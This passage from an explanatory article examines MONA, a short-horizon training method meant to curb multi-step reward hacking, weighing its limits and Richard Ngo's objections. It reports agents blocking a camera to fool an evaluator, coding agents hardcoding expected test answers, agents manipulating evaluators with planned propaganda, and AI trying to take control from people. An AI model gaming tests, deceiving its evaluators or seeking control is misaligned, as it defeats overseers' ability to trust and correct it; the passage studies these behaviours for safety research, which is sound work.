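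An agent with little training rarely pushes a box into the hole, let alone blocks a camera first. Heath acknowledges that this may explain the absence of hacking, and that longer training could make the agent more capable or bring the hacking back. The result doesn't show either that learned approval is safe or that it is too weak to teach the task.

Training the second classifier also requires someone to know which recorded attempts were hacks. Real evaluators would lack this advantage where MONA is most useful, because those are the cases in which people can't recognize hacks.

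### What a short horizon gives up

MONA doesn't address deception that fits into one step. A chatbot that flatters a user in a single reply still gets its reward. In the programming experiment, models sometimes wrote programs that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. This hack occurs within the second step, so MONA didn't discourage it, though the penalty for long programs did. Asking the agent to explain each action can help an evaluator understand the purpose of an unfamiliar plan, but it also gives the agent another chance to persuade the evaluator.

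The defense of MONA here is that single steps are easier to check and usually do less damage. How true that is depends on the size of a step. If one step is a whole migration, the evaluator still has to judge a long stretch of work. If it is a single command, the evaluator has thousands to rate, and one command can still delete a database. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the evaluator can judge accurately, but too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in one step. For a very capable agent, there may be no size that satisfies both conditions.

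MONA also loses good strategies that people can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol (move 37 of their second game) that looked to experts like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An evaluator judging moves one at a time would probably have rated it poorly, so MONA would have had difficulty teaching it. AlphaGo could safely learn such moves because its reward, winning the game, was exactly what its designers wanted. When a coding agent makes a baffling choice and then passes its tests, the choice may be brilliant or may have exploited the tests, and MONA gives up the brilliant choices to avoid the exploits.

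For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Shah wrote at the time that there was little serious reward hacking, and even less that took several steps. That is no longer the case. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents often cheat, for example by writing the expected answers to automated tests into their code. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between coding agents' scores and the real quality of their work grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points in projects of under 10,000 lines and 100 points in projects of over 25,000 lines. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), several attempts to cheat took more than 30 steps, although none of them earned any reward.

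These studies show that longer tasks give agents more opportunities for reward hacking. They don't test whether MONA would reduce it, or how much less useful work agents would do under MONA.

### The case against short-sighted training

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training agents on one-step approval makes evaluation much harder for little gain in safety, because evaluators must predict results they could otherwise observe. Under ordinary training, they can wait for the reply to an email before rewarding the agent, whereas one-step training requires them to judge the email when the agent sends it. To train an agent that achieves more than they could, they would have to understand in advance why each of its steps will work.

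The objection to the supposed gain is partly mathematical. Let M(s, a) be any approval for taking action a in state s. Then there is an ordinary reward for which M is exactly the long-term value of each action:

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

In Camera Dropbox without discounting, five moves from the end, the best move has a total value (approval plus immediate reward) of 0.95, and the best move after it has 0.96. The formula gives the first of these moves a reward of −0.01, the penalty for making a move. Nothing follows the last move, so its reward is its full value, 0.99. A long-horizon agent trained on these rewards would learn to deliver one box, just like the MONA agent. If the two kinds of training can lead to the same best behavior, a short horizon doesn't in itself rule out long-term planning. An agent might even learn to make long-term plans to work out which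 action the evaluator will approve of.

One reply is that an approval is equivalent to the reward derived from it, but people don't write rewards by that formula. In practice, engineers have to choose between two imperfect kinds of feedback, and mistakes affect the two differently. Suppose an evaluator overrates a pointless check by 0.02. If the rating is an ordinary reward, the agent can run the check 50 times and collect an extra point. If it is a one-step approval, the mistake matters only when the check was already within 0.02 of the best alternative. This seems to be a real advantage of approval, though it shrinks as the evaluator's mistakes get bigger.

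A harder objection is that a forecast good enough to train a highly capable agent is also good enough to expose the evaluator to manipulation. For example, an AI system might write a novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda spread across the later chapters. To judge the first paragraph well, the evaluator has to imagine where the story is going, and if they imagine it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence them before the system has written it. Imagining less detail might prevent this, but the evaluator may then be unable to reward plans whose value depends on details, such as making a particular bolt for a rocket months before anyone needs it.

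MONA accepts the loss of capability. An evaluator who can't follow a plan shouldn't approve it, even if it would work. The objection is therefore strongest against the hope that one-step agents will keep up with agents trained on outcomes, and weaker against using one-step agents where a hidden failure would do great harm.

It is also unclear how capable agents trained this way could be. A commenter on the post asked whether a computer-using agent would just learn to impress its judges. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. While booking a restaurant table, for example, it might click on the menu because an inattentive evaluator approved. The evaluator would then see the mistake and approve of going back. This works only for mistakes the agent can undo, and it could not undo deleting a backup.

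The last concern is that a language model can reason about its own future while choosing a single step, and might pick one that commits its later steps to a plan. Farquhar and colleagues call this a reasonable concern, which they credit largely to discussions like Ngo's. MONA doesn't reward such a choice, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't make it. Steps that each look best to the evaluator could also add up to a hack by accident, though the researchers think this is much less likely than finding one by deliberate search.

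The training horizon may affect an agent's aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that an AI that seeks reward for each action might be less likely to try to take control from people than one that seeks reward over a whole attempt, and just as useful in typical cases. This is still a hypothesis. The MONA experiments measured what agents did in small tasks, so they can't show whether a more capable agent would come to care only about its next step.
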